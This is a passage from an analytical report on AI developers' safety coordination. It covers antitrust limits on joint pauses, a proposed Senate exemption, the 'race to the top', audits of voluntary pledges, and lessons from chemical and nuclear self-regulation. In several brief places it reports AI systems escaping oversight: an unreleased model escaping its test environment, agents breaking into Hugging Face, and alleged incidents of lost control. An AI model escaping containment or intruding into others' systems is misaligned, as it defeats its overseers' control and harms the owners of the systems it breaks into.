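- Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the division, said that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products and that the law already permits legitimate collaboration on safety.

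These assurances are most useful for the first two designs in the table. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said they didn't see antitrust law as an obstacle to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. The Mondaq analysis calls that statement a useful model for AI threats, but notes that it doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development. The statement also can't stop private plaintiffs from suing.

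The two agencies have been slow to issue new guidance. They withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that they were working on an update. In September, Woodward's department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety. The AI guidance it announced on December 3 instead covers how prosecutors should judge companies' own compliance programmes, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026).

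Developers can ask for a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a proposed agreement. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. According to Just Security, the answers often take months. That delay is a serious problem for companies responding to an urgent threat, but less so for a testing pledge meant to last for years. Drafters should therefore seek a letter before anyone signs, though it won't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general.

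The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research ventures under the rule of reason. Ventures that notify the government can also limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. A joint laboratory that designed safety tests might well qualify. The act doesn't generally protect agreements that restrict members' other research, so it would do little to protect an agreement to pause.

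### The argument over an exemption

The main proposal is the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill that Democrat Adam Schiff and Republican Jim Banks introduced in July. It would let companies share information about serious AI security risks and agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI. Before starting an agreed delay, they would have to tell the Justice Department which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict, but they wouldn't need its approval.

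If sued, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk, with no more than an insubstantial part of their conduct serving any other purpose. Even then, a court could stop the agreement if the Attorney General showed that it was reasonably likely to increase the overall risk.

A pledge to spend 30 days testing for biological dangers could probably qualify for the bill's protection. But the companies might lose that protection if Birch's emails showed that Birch mainly wanted time to catch up with Alder. The bill also exempts the companies' notices from public-records requests, so drafters should publish the terms.

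The strongest argument for the bill concerns delays that no company wants to make alone. Just Security notes that a recent executive order calls for a voluntary 30-day government review before release. If several developers who wouldn't allow 90 days alone agreed to do so together, their agreement might be illegal. The article isn't neutral, because its writers' institute developed an earlier version of the proposal and advised the bill's sponsors.

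Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology firms fear that the largest companies would use an exemption to protect themselves, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request a ruse. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies seeking a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, much more than the narrow waiver for safety conversations that Amodei mentioned.

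Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance or business review letters. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Guidance is probably enough for sharing threat information and for voluntary tests. But it would leave companies that agree to an enforceable delay exposed to lawsuits like *Buist*. Anyone who wants such agreements should therefore support either a narrow exemption or a law that makes the delay compulsory.

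The bill's prospects are uncertain. Senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

### Letting the government set the rule

Felstead considers a legal mandate the cleanest solution, because companies that obey the same law haven't conspired. The proposed Frontier Act would move toward such a mandate. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". Alder and Birch can lobby together for such a law, since the Supreme Court generally protects joint requests to government from antitrust claims.

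Informal government encouragement gives developers much less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies couldn't excuse price-fixing by showing that officials had known about it and tacitly approved. They therefore shouldn't treat a voluntary White House accord as permission to agree on release dates.

### European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly coordinate without a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that, in EU officials' view, evidence of concerted practices or information exchange can be enough in cases about pricing algorithms, even without a formal agreement. Companies can defend a restriction by proving that it produces benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, goes no further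 than necessary and leaves enough competition.

Downward clauses need particular care. In 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond the legal minimum, although they had the technology to do better. It fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million, but did not fine Daimler because it had revealed the cartel. A clause that lets Alder and Birch cut their testing together could look similar, so the drafter should avoid setting a common maximum and leave each company free to exceed the agreed level.

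## Testing whether one developer's safety leadership raises its rivals' standards

Competition law pushes developers towards promises that don't mention rivals, and a promise like that does much more good if rivals copy it anyway. Anthropic claims they often do, and calls this a race to the top, in which one developer's higher safety standards lead the others to raise theirs.

Amodei describes several ways a careful developer can raise its rivals' standards. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes. Good researchers want to work there, so rivals have to match its practices to compete for them. Customers and journalists sometimes put similar pressure on rivals. Detailed public reports about risk also help society oversee the whole industry.

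He gives the most detail about recruits. When someone accepts a job because of a particular practice at Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few people have done this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail".

In this approach, the leader moves first and attaches no conditions, unlike in a reciprocal commitment. That shouldn't work in a prisoner's dilemma, because Birch still does better by weakening its safeguards. The race to the top therefore depends on recruits, customers and publicity changing the payoffs. If Birch would lose enough good researchers by weakening its safeguards while Alder kept its own, the game would become an assurance game, in which Birch does best by matching Alder.

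Companies can relieve these pressures by changing only what outsiders can see. Birch might win back its recruits by publishing a policy with the right title, even if it changes little else. The evidence about recruits is also only Amodei's word. He names no practice or company, and a company can take an interest in something without adopting it. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will praise whatever it is known for, which could mislead rivals about what recruits want.

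### What a fair test needs

If Alder starts outside testing in March and Birch starts in June, Alder's example may not have influenced Birch's decision. Anyone testing the claim should ask four questions.

1. Did Birch decide after Alder did, or was it already planning the change?
2. Did something else push both companies, such as an accident, a new law or a request from a government?
3. Did Birch copy the substance? Giving testers 30 days with an unreleased model is very different from giving them an afternoon.
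4. Do companies also copy each other's retreats? Someone who counts only the improvements will overrate the benefit of having a leader.

Dates alone rarely settle the second question. An internal email in which Birch's recruiters complained of losing people over its testing would be much better evidence.

### How safety frameworks spread

The spread of safety frameworks is the most obvious success for the race to the top.

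| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first framework |
| October 2023 | Leading developers set out their safety policies at the British government's request, before its AI summit |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a first version of its framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its framework, and days later 16 companies promise governments in Seoul that they will publish theirs |
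| February 2025 | The Seoul deadline arrives, and Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI publish frameworks or drafts |

OpenAI published its policy three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind published its own eight months after Anthropic, both before the Seoul promise. This timing fits the claim fairly well, although the British government was already asking for policies of this kind. METR, then part of another nonprofit, may also have influenced both companies, because it had helped develop the idea and was promoting it to developers.

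The deadline better explains the frameworks that appeared in February 2025. But the companies' promises in Seoul were a lot like what Anthropic had published in 2023, and lawmakers later drew on the same model. Anthropic's example therefore probably did raise standards, though it seems to have influenced the later companies mainly through governments.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, described the commitments in companies' first frameworks as relatively vague, short on justification and openly preliminary. He thought this was a sensible way to start, because companies could publish something rough and improve it as they learned. He suggested judging companies by how often they revised their frameworks and whether they eventually resolved the open questions. Counting the companies that have frameworks doesn't measure either of these,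 and a revision can also remove a commitment.

### Copying downward

Clauses that let a developer do less because of its rivals spread even faster than the frameworks did, reaching three leading developers within about six months. Anthropic went first, broadening its exception for careless competitors in October 2024. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its own adoption of safety measures might depend on other organisations, and OpenAI added a similar clause that April. They may have reached the idea separately, since all three faced the same competition. But the timing is as strong as the evidence from timing for the frameworks, so anyone who credits Anthropic with spreading the frameworks should take seriously the possibility that it also helped spread the exceptions.

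Developers that cut their safeguards because a rival did are harder to find. A month after OpenAI's clause appeared, and days before Anthropic had to meet its own security standard, Anthropic narrowed that standard to exclude some sophisticated insiders. It didn't cite OpenAI, and the approaching deadline is a more likely reason. Google DeepMind's next revision, in September 2025, instead covered more dangers.

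Williams and Freund feared that rivals would use Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite as an excuse. The closest any came was in September 2026, when Altman said that frameworks like Anthropic's and OpenAI's had served their purpose but had focused mainly on finished models. A company could say that before abandoning its framework. But Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman also said OpenAI was taking an extra precaution. It now writes a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. He hoped other developers would build on this, so OpenAI is also trying to lead a race to the top.

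None of this rules out unannounced copying, since a company that cuts its testing because a rival did has no reason to say so publicly.

### Who first called for slowing down

In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A few days later OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. This proposal may not have been imitation, because OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already raised the possibility of a collective agreement to limit how much AI capability grows each year.

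OpenAI also slowed down first. On August 18, 2026, almost a month before Amodei's first essay on pacing, it said it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and expanded monitoring. It added that its largest planned frontier run was still on hold (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*). Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, links the decision to the escape of an unreleased model from its test environment.

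That incident seems to have changed Altman's mind as well. In 2023 he had criticised the open letter calling for a six-month pause. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, he compared the event to science fiction and said AI development might have to slow down. According to Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, he had struggled to think of a way to slow down that wouldn't shut out competitors or look like collusion. A frightening accident at his own company is a simpler explanation for his change of view than Anthropic's example.

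In July, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed that developers voluntarily share models for review up to 30 days before release, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*.

### The pledge of September 12

Embedded evaluators are a better test because Anthropic promised something specific on a known date without waiting for anyone else. Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time on September 12. An hour later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and Hassabis said at 7 p.m. that the essay pointed in the right direction. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counts nine hours from the first statement to the last.

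Only Altman matched the specific promise of embedded evaluators. He called them a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to the Associated Press's *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The posts by Musk and Hassabis that Berkowitz quotes don't mention evaluators.

Delivering the access took longer. Anthropic announced METR's employee-level access on October 15, 33 days after the pledge, and OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on November 16, after 65 days. OpenAI's evaluators have narrower assignments and less access, and Mowshowitz concludes that the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's commitment. Anthropic's access also varies by evaluator, with CNA describing three tiers and employee-like access only in METR's.

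In October, Google published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for its new frontier model. The report runs to 217 pages and has sections on independent external testing and on monitoring AI systems. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, found that it often concentrated on the wrong details, gave scores he couldn't interpret and used comparisons that favoured the new model. Outside tests of a model also don't give evaluators an employee's view of how the company behaves.

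The burst of agreement may also have had political causes. The midterm elections were 51 days away, an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning, and members of Congress wanted to act. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. California sued OpenAI the same week the company announced its evaluators, over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents of lost control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI said its evaluators supported its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz notes that the company didn't mention Altman's September pledge.

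Political pressure can explain why OpenAI wanted to promise some kind of outside scrutiny that autumn, but it doesn't explain as well why Altman accepted the same form of scrutiny within hours of Amodei proposing it. Anthropic's example probably affected what OpenAI promised and when, but had much less effect on what OpenAI delivered. Rivals might have copied a more precise pledge more faithfully. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, publish assessments promptly and disclose any limits on access. Outsiders can more easily check whether a company has adopted those terms than whether it has granted "employee-like access".

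### The delay of November 30

Amodei's second essay announced two measures that a rival could copy: the six-week training delay and the 14-day wait before using a new frontier model in capabilities research. OpenAI replied within hours but didn't announce a delay or waiting period of its own. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, says the reply was less detailed than Amodei's proposals.

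OpenAI's main idea also came from its own chief scientist, Pachocki. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) notes that the post builds on his essay of November 22, eight days before Amodei's. OpenAI's new step was to release figures on its models' perplexity over time, although it considers them commercially sensitive. Outsiders can't verify the figures, because OpenAI measured them on its own private code.

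OpenAI pointed to its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models as proof of its restraint, and said the pause had a "real competitive cost". Anthropic first disclosed its delay in the October 26 prospectus, saying it had made the choice "recently". The dates are therefore at least as consistent with Anthropic following OpenAI as with OpenAI following Anthropic. However, OpenAI paused after a series of security incidents, while Anthropic says no incident prompted its delay.

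OpenAI also complained that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers work to comparable standards. If that is true even of OpenAI, which follows Anthropic closely, much of what Anthropic does internally can't be setting an example for its rivals.

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, by Freedom Bunker's count. These releases can't show how Google responded to the delay, because they came before November 30. They did come after Hassabis had welcomed the call for pacing, but companies train models long before releasing them, and Google had been trying to catch up after falling behind Anthropic and OpenAI (The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*). Anthropic kept releasing models too. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay, and two more models came out on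 November 9 (Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*).

A better test would be whether any rival announces a comparable delay or waiting period before Anthropic starts training in January. Rivals might be more willing to do this if investors rewarded it. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

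### Does the leader also speed up the race?

A safety-minded company can lead the industry only if it builds powerful models, but those models give rivals a reason to hurry. Amodei acknowledges "a real tension here". He thinks the race to the top works best for the company in front, but admits that leading also accelerates the field.

Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade, because Anthropic draws rivals into racing towards superintelligence as well as towards safety standards he considers far too low. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still raise others' standards, though less powerfully. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, objects that Anthropic sets a bad example by existing. If people who fear AI are building it, he argues, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Albergotti (2025) reports the remark in *White House feud with Anthropic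 reveals broader AI safety concerns*, but thinks Anthropic's leaders are sincere.

Anthropic replies that powerful AI is probably coming regardless, so it is better to have careful companies at the frontier. It calls this "a calculated bet" in a passage quoted by Lawfare. Amodei says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead. In October he wrote that Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

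This argument depends heavily on the word "regardless". Other companies would certainly build powerful AI without Anthropic, but they might do it more slowly. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A rival that wants to keep pace has to speed up too.

Both sides can be right about the direction of each effect, so the sizes of the effects matter. Suppose that without Alder, each of its four rivals would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one rival causes a catastrophe is about 18.5%. Alder then enters the race with a 1% risk of its own.

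| Effect of Alder on its rivals | Each rival's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Alder doesn't exist | 5% | 18.5% |
| Its example lowers their risk by one point | 4% | 15.9% |
| Its example lowers their risk by half a point, but faster racing adds a point | 5.5% | 21.0% |

With these made-up numbers, Alder makes the world safer only if the two effects together bring its rivals' risk below about 4.8%. Nobody has measured either effect for a real developer. Evidence that rivals adopted frameworks or evaluators is relevant only to the first effect, so it can't show that Anthropic has reduced the overall danger.

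### Why strict standards spread in other industries

Economists and political scientists have better evidence of strict standards spreading in other industries. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect. US law let California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country. Carmakers met those limits to sell cars there, and in 1990 Congress raised the national standards to California's level while letting the state go further again. Something similar happened in Europe. German carmakers already made cleaner cars for the American market, so they had less to lose from strict European rules and stood to gain an advantage over competitors that didn't.

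California had leverage because it could keep dirty cars out of a huge market. Later research also suggests that sales matter. Perkins and Neumayer (2012) found that developing countries that exported more cars and parts to countries with strict car emission standards tended to have stricter standards themselves.

Anthropic can set an example for Google, but it can't stop Google from selling a model that doesn't follow that example. California and the EU can set conditions for developers that want to do business there, which may be one reason frameworks spread further once governments took them up.

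Even a government's market power can spread some safeguards abroad more easily than others. The legal scholar Anu Bradford argues in *The Brussels Effect* that a company will apply a strict rule worldwide when making separate versions of its product would be too difficult or expensive. A developer can easily make a model refuse more questions in Europe than elsewhere, but it would find it hard to protect the same weights from theft for European customers only. A strict security rule in one large market could therefore protect people everywhere.

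Vogel's best examples also concern products. An inspector can measure an imported car's exhaust but cannot tell from it how much the factory polluted. Many AI safeguards are more like limits on the factory's pollution, because they cover training, security and the use of models inside the company.

Certificates can partly solve this problem. ISO 14001 is a voluntary standard for how companies manage their effects on the environment. Buyers can't tell from a product how its maker manages pollution, but Prakash and Potoski (2006) found that the standard spread more in countries whose main export markets had already adopted it. A bank or hospital could similarly refuse to buy from any AI developer without a certificate from independent evaluators. Google would then have more reason to follow Anthropic's example, since it would lose sales if it didn't.

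## Judging joint pledges by their record

AI developers have signed three prominent joint pledges. They made eight commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and signed an accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Someone drafting a pledge can learn a lot from how companies have kept these promises, but can easily credit a pledge with things that would have happened anyway.

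Suppose Alder and Birch sign a pledge to give outsiders more time to test their models, while Cedar and Dogwood refuse. These are the average days of testing at each pair:

| | Year before the pledge | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder and Birch (signed) | 20 | 24 | +4 |
| Cedar and Dogwood (refused) | 5 | 15 | +10 |

The companies that signed the pledge already tested for longer than the others before they signed, so their longer testing now doesn't show that the pledge worked. The companies that refused to sign have also improved more since then. Perhaps a new law pushed all four companies to improve, and the pledge made no difference.

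An auditor therefore needs figures from before and after the pledge, for both signers and non-signers. The auditor also has to turn the pledge's wording into items that two people would score the same way, and leave out duties that don't apply to the company being scored. To tell whether lapses spread, the auditor needs to know when each lapse happened and what reason the company gave. No study of the AI pledges has all of this, though several have some.

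| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signers | 7 companies, later 16 | 16 companies, later 20 | 6 companies and President Trump |
| Main duties | Test models, protect weights, share information, report publicly | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 and follow it | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, a board committee |
| What releases a signer | Regulation covering the same issues | A signer may change its approach if it explains why | Nothing reported |
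| Penalty | None | None | None |
| Record | Average score of 53% | 12 of 20 published a framework | Too early to score |

All three pledges are bundles of unilateral commitments, not assurance contracts. The White House said in 2023 that companies would carry out their commitments immediately, regardless of how many others signed. The Seoul text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, has no joining threshold and doesn't mention rivals' conduct. The 2026 signers wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The record of these pledges can show whether companies keep promises they make together, but not whether a threat to respond in kind would have deterred them from breaking those promises.

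### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first. Eight more companies followed in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

The first version covered only models more powerful than any the industry had already released, including GPT-4, so a company whose next model fell slightly short of GPT-4 had promised nothing about it. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signing company's own best, which is much better drafting because it also binds companies whose models trail the industry's best.

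The most thorough audit is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The team split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scored 16 companies on evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item independently, agreed on 76% of the scores, and settled the rest with their colleagues. The team blames much of the disagreement on vague wording, such as a promise to work on "protecting children".

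Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

Some of the scores are misleading. Companies averaged 92% for marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them didn't make models that produce either, so they passed automatically. The eight that did averaged 84%. The average for protecting model weights was either 17% or 23%, depending on whether Palantir gets the zero in Wang and colleagues' text or the full marks in their tables. But companies have good reasons to keep their security arrangements secret, and the researchers counted a lack of published evidence as a zero, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise.

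Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other signers. The first seven signers also did better than the next eight, by 69% to 45%. These are nearly the same finding, because six of the first seven belonged to the forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%. This suggests that signing early made little difference by itself, though one company is weak evidence. The forum may have helped its members, or companies that already took safety seriously may have been more likely to join it.

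Wang and colleagues didn't score any companies that refused to sign. They also looked for anything a company had done since the start of 2023, so a practice that began in March could count towards a promise made in July. So their scores show how closely companies' published conduct matched the pledge, but not whether the pledge changed that conduct.

In the spring of 2025, after the researchers' cut-off date, Google published its test results for Gemini 2.5 Pro late and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. OpenAI said it hadn't published a card because GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model. It didn't cite Google's delay, although the timing might suggest that one company's lapse had encouraged the other's.

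### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul signers made more demanding commitments. Each agreed to define the level at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below that level, and publish both in a safety framework before the next AI summit, in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below the level it had set.

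Publication was the easiest duty to check, and many companies did not fulfill it. Just after the deadline, the campaign group the Midas Project reported that most of the original 16 companies had missed at least one part of the promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Four more companies had joined by then or soon after, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 12 companies with published policies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) counts eight signers without one, including IBM, Samsung, Mistral and all three Chinese signers.

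Companies that did publish often committed to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

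The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, since those industries have had decades to develop their methods. Stelling and colleagues also scored companies' written policies rather than their conduct, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly. The contrast is still useful to people drafting pledges. Most signers published a document, which was the part of the promise anyone could check, but the pledge let them decide how demanding it would be.

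The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) provides the best available comparison with non-signers. Seven experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators, on a scale where 4.0 is an A. Seven of the nine companies had signed in Seoul.

| Company | Signed in Seoul | Published a framework | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 2.28 |
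| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Yes | No | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Yes | No | 0.33 |

The signers average 1.45 and the non-signers 0.67. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind account for most of that gap, and all three had published frameworks before the Seoul summit. The other four signers average 0.80, barely above the non-signers, and Mistral scored lower than both non-signers. These scores, like the table about Alder and Birch, are what we would expect if careful companies were more willing to sign and the pledge did little to change the rest.

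This comparison includes only two non-signers, both Chinese, so it can't settle the question. The panel's views may also have affected the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risks and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release open-weight models, whose customers can add their own safety controls.

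The Seoul record offers some evidence on whether lapses spread. After February 2025, any company that regretted publishing a framework could have cited the eight that hadn't as a reason to withdraw. None of the 12 that had published seems to have done so, since Stelling and colleagues could still score 12 frameworks that December. This is mildly reassuring, but most of the eight weren't close rivals of the leading developers, and a withdrawal by Google would have been a much harder test.

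The promise to stop in extreme cases has held up less well. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their promises to pause by mid-2026, and some had made pausing depend on competitors. The institute's reviewers accused them of moving the goalposts. The four retreats are consistent with the fear that one company's retreat will prompt others, but the institute doesn't show that any company retreated because another had. Each may have found the promise harder to accept as its models approached the danger levels.

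It is also unclear whether they broke the Seoul pledge. Signers had reserved the right to change their approach, as long as they explained the changes publicly. Anthropic gave detailed reasons for its February 2026 rewrite, so it can argue that it complied. This exception is even broader than the competitor clauses in companies' own policies, because a signer doesn't have to show that a rival has done anything wrong. Some companies may not have met even the requirement to explain their changes, since Stelling and colleagues found that certain commitments had weakened without a clear justification.

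### The White House accord of 2026

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the 2026 accord. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the two earlier pledges, did not, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes the accord as a one-page text that isn't legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

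The signers agreed to four layers of protection. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and make sure they don't hack into systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an independent auditor or evaluator will check it again. A committee of independent directors will receive everyone's reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

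This structure is better than that of the earlier pledges, because each signer has to let somebody else check its work. But the auditor checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If Alder plans to test its models for one afternoon and does so, it passes. Signers also haven't agreed on a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. News reports of the text mention no deadline.

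The accord shows why an auditor needs to know what companies were doing before they signed. Anthropic and OpenAI now have outside evaluators, but 17 days before signing, both had already promised to admit them. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI provide a better test. If they appoint independent auditors with real access in the next year, the accord will deserve some of the credit.

Signing a pledge that carries no penalties reveals little about what a company will accept when its promises have legal consequences. Meta signed all three of these pledges but declined to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with binding law. xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter.

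### What the employees' statement adds

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 employee statement, isn't a fourth joint pledge. The signers don't control their companies' training schedules, so they couldn't promise on their employers' behalf to slow down.

It is better evidence of what many of these employees would accept. Their complaint about competitive pressure suggests they see the situation as an assurance game. But employees who worry about safety were probably more likely to sign, and executives may see the payoffs differently.

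Employees could turn a statement like this into a commitment by promising something they do control. For example, engineers at Alder and Birch might agree to refuse to work on any model that had not been tested by outsiders. The promise would take effect once 200 people at each company had signed, which would make it an assurance contract. Alder's management would have to take it seriously if its 200 signers were hard to replace.

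### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Older industries have much longer records. In December 1984, gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, but the disaster damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Canadian producers responded in 1985 with a programme called Responsible Care. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1988 and required every member to take part.

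Members agreed to follow codes on pollution, plant safety, emergency planning and other matters. Through the 1990s they mostly reported on their own progress. The association didn't require independent inspections, and companies that fell behind faced few consequences.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results. American factories have to report their toxic emissions to the government whether or not they belong to the association, so King and Lenox could follow members and non-members from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. They compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of the same size and industry, and gave more weight to more toxic chemicals.

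They found that companies that polluted heavily for their sector were more likely to belong to the programme. Members also improved more slowly than non-members after it began. Unlike in the case of Alder and Birch, the chemical companies that joined started out worse than those that didn't, but in both cases the signers made less progress.

Heavy polluters gain the most from joining a programme like this, because they get to share a respectable name with cleaner companies. Economists call this adverse selection. Lenox and Jennifer Nash examined it in 2003 by comparing who joined four trade associations' environmental programmes, including Responsible Care. They concluded that a credible threat of expulsion helps keep out companies that only want the reputation.

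Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later studied Responsible Care with methods designed to account for differences between companies that join and those that don't. They estimated that members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable non-members' plants. But in a separate study, they found that the programme had reduced accidents at members' plants by roughly two-thirds.

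Differences in companies' incentives can explain these results. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and can kill its workers, so a company that learns how to prevent one has a strong reason to do so. Routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours, which gives the company less reason to prevent it. A pledge without penalties may therefore work quite well when members mainly need advice, and badly when they have to give something up for other people's benefit.

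Developers have a stronger incentive to keep some AI safeguards than others. A developer doesn't want its agents to break into other companies' computers, because it can expect lawsuits and a government investigation. It has much less to lose from releasing a model that makes a biological attack slightly more likely, since victims may never be able to trace the attack to that model. Drafters should concentrate inspections and penalties on the safeguards that developers have less incentive to keep.

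### Peer review in the nuclear industry

The American nuclear industry built a much stronger system after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. That December, the companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and all of them joined. Joseph Rees tells its early history in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could destroy the industry.

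About every two years, the institute sends a team to inspect each plant. The team includes experienced staff from other companies, who can take good ideas back to their own plants. The institute gives the plant a rating and keeps its reports confidential. But chief executives learn how their plants compare at a private annual meeting, so a company can't hide a poor rating from the peers whose opinion its chief executive probably values most.

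A poor rating also costs money. The plants share a mutual insurer, which requires them to belong to the institute and considers its ratings when setting premiums. US law also requires every reactor owner to help pay for a very large accident at any reactor.

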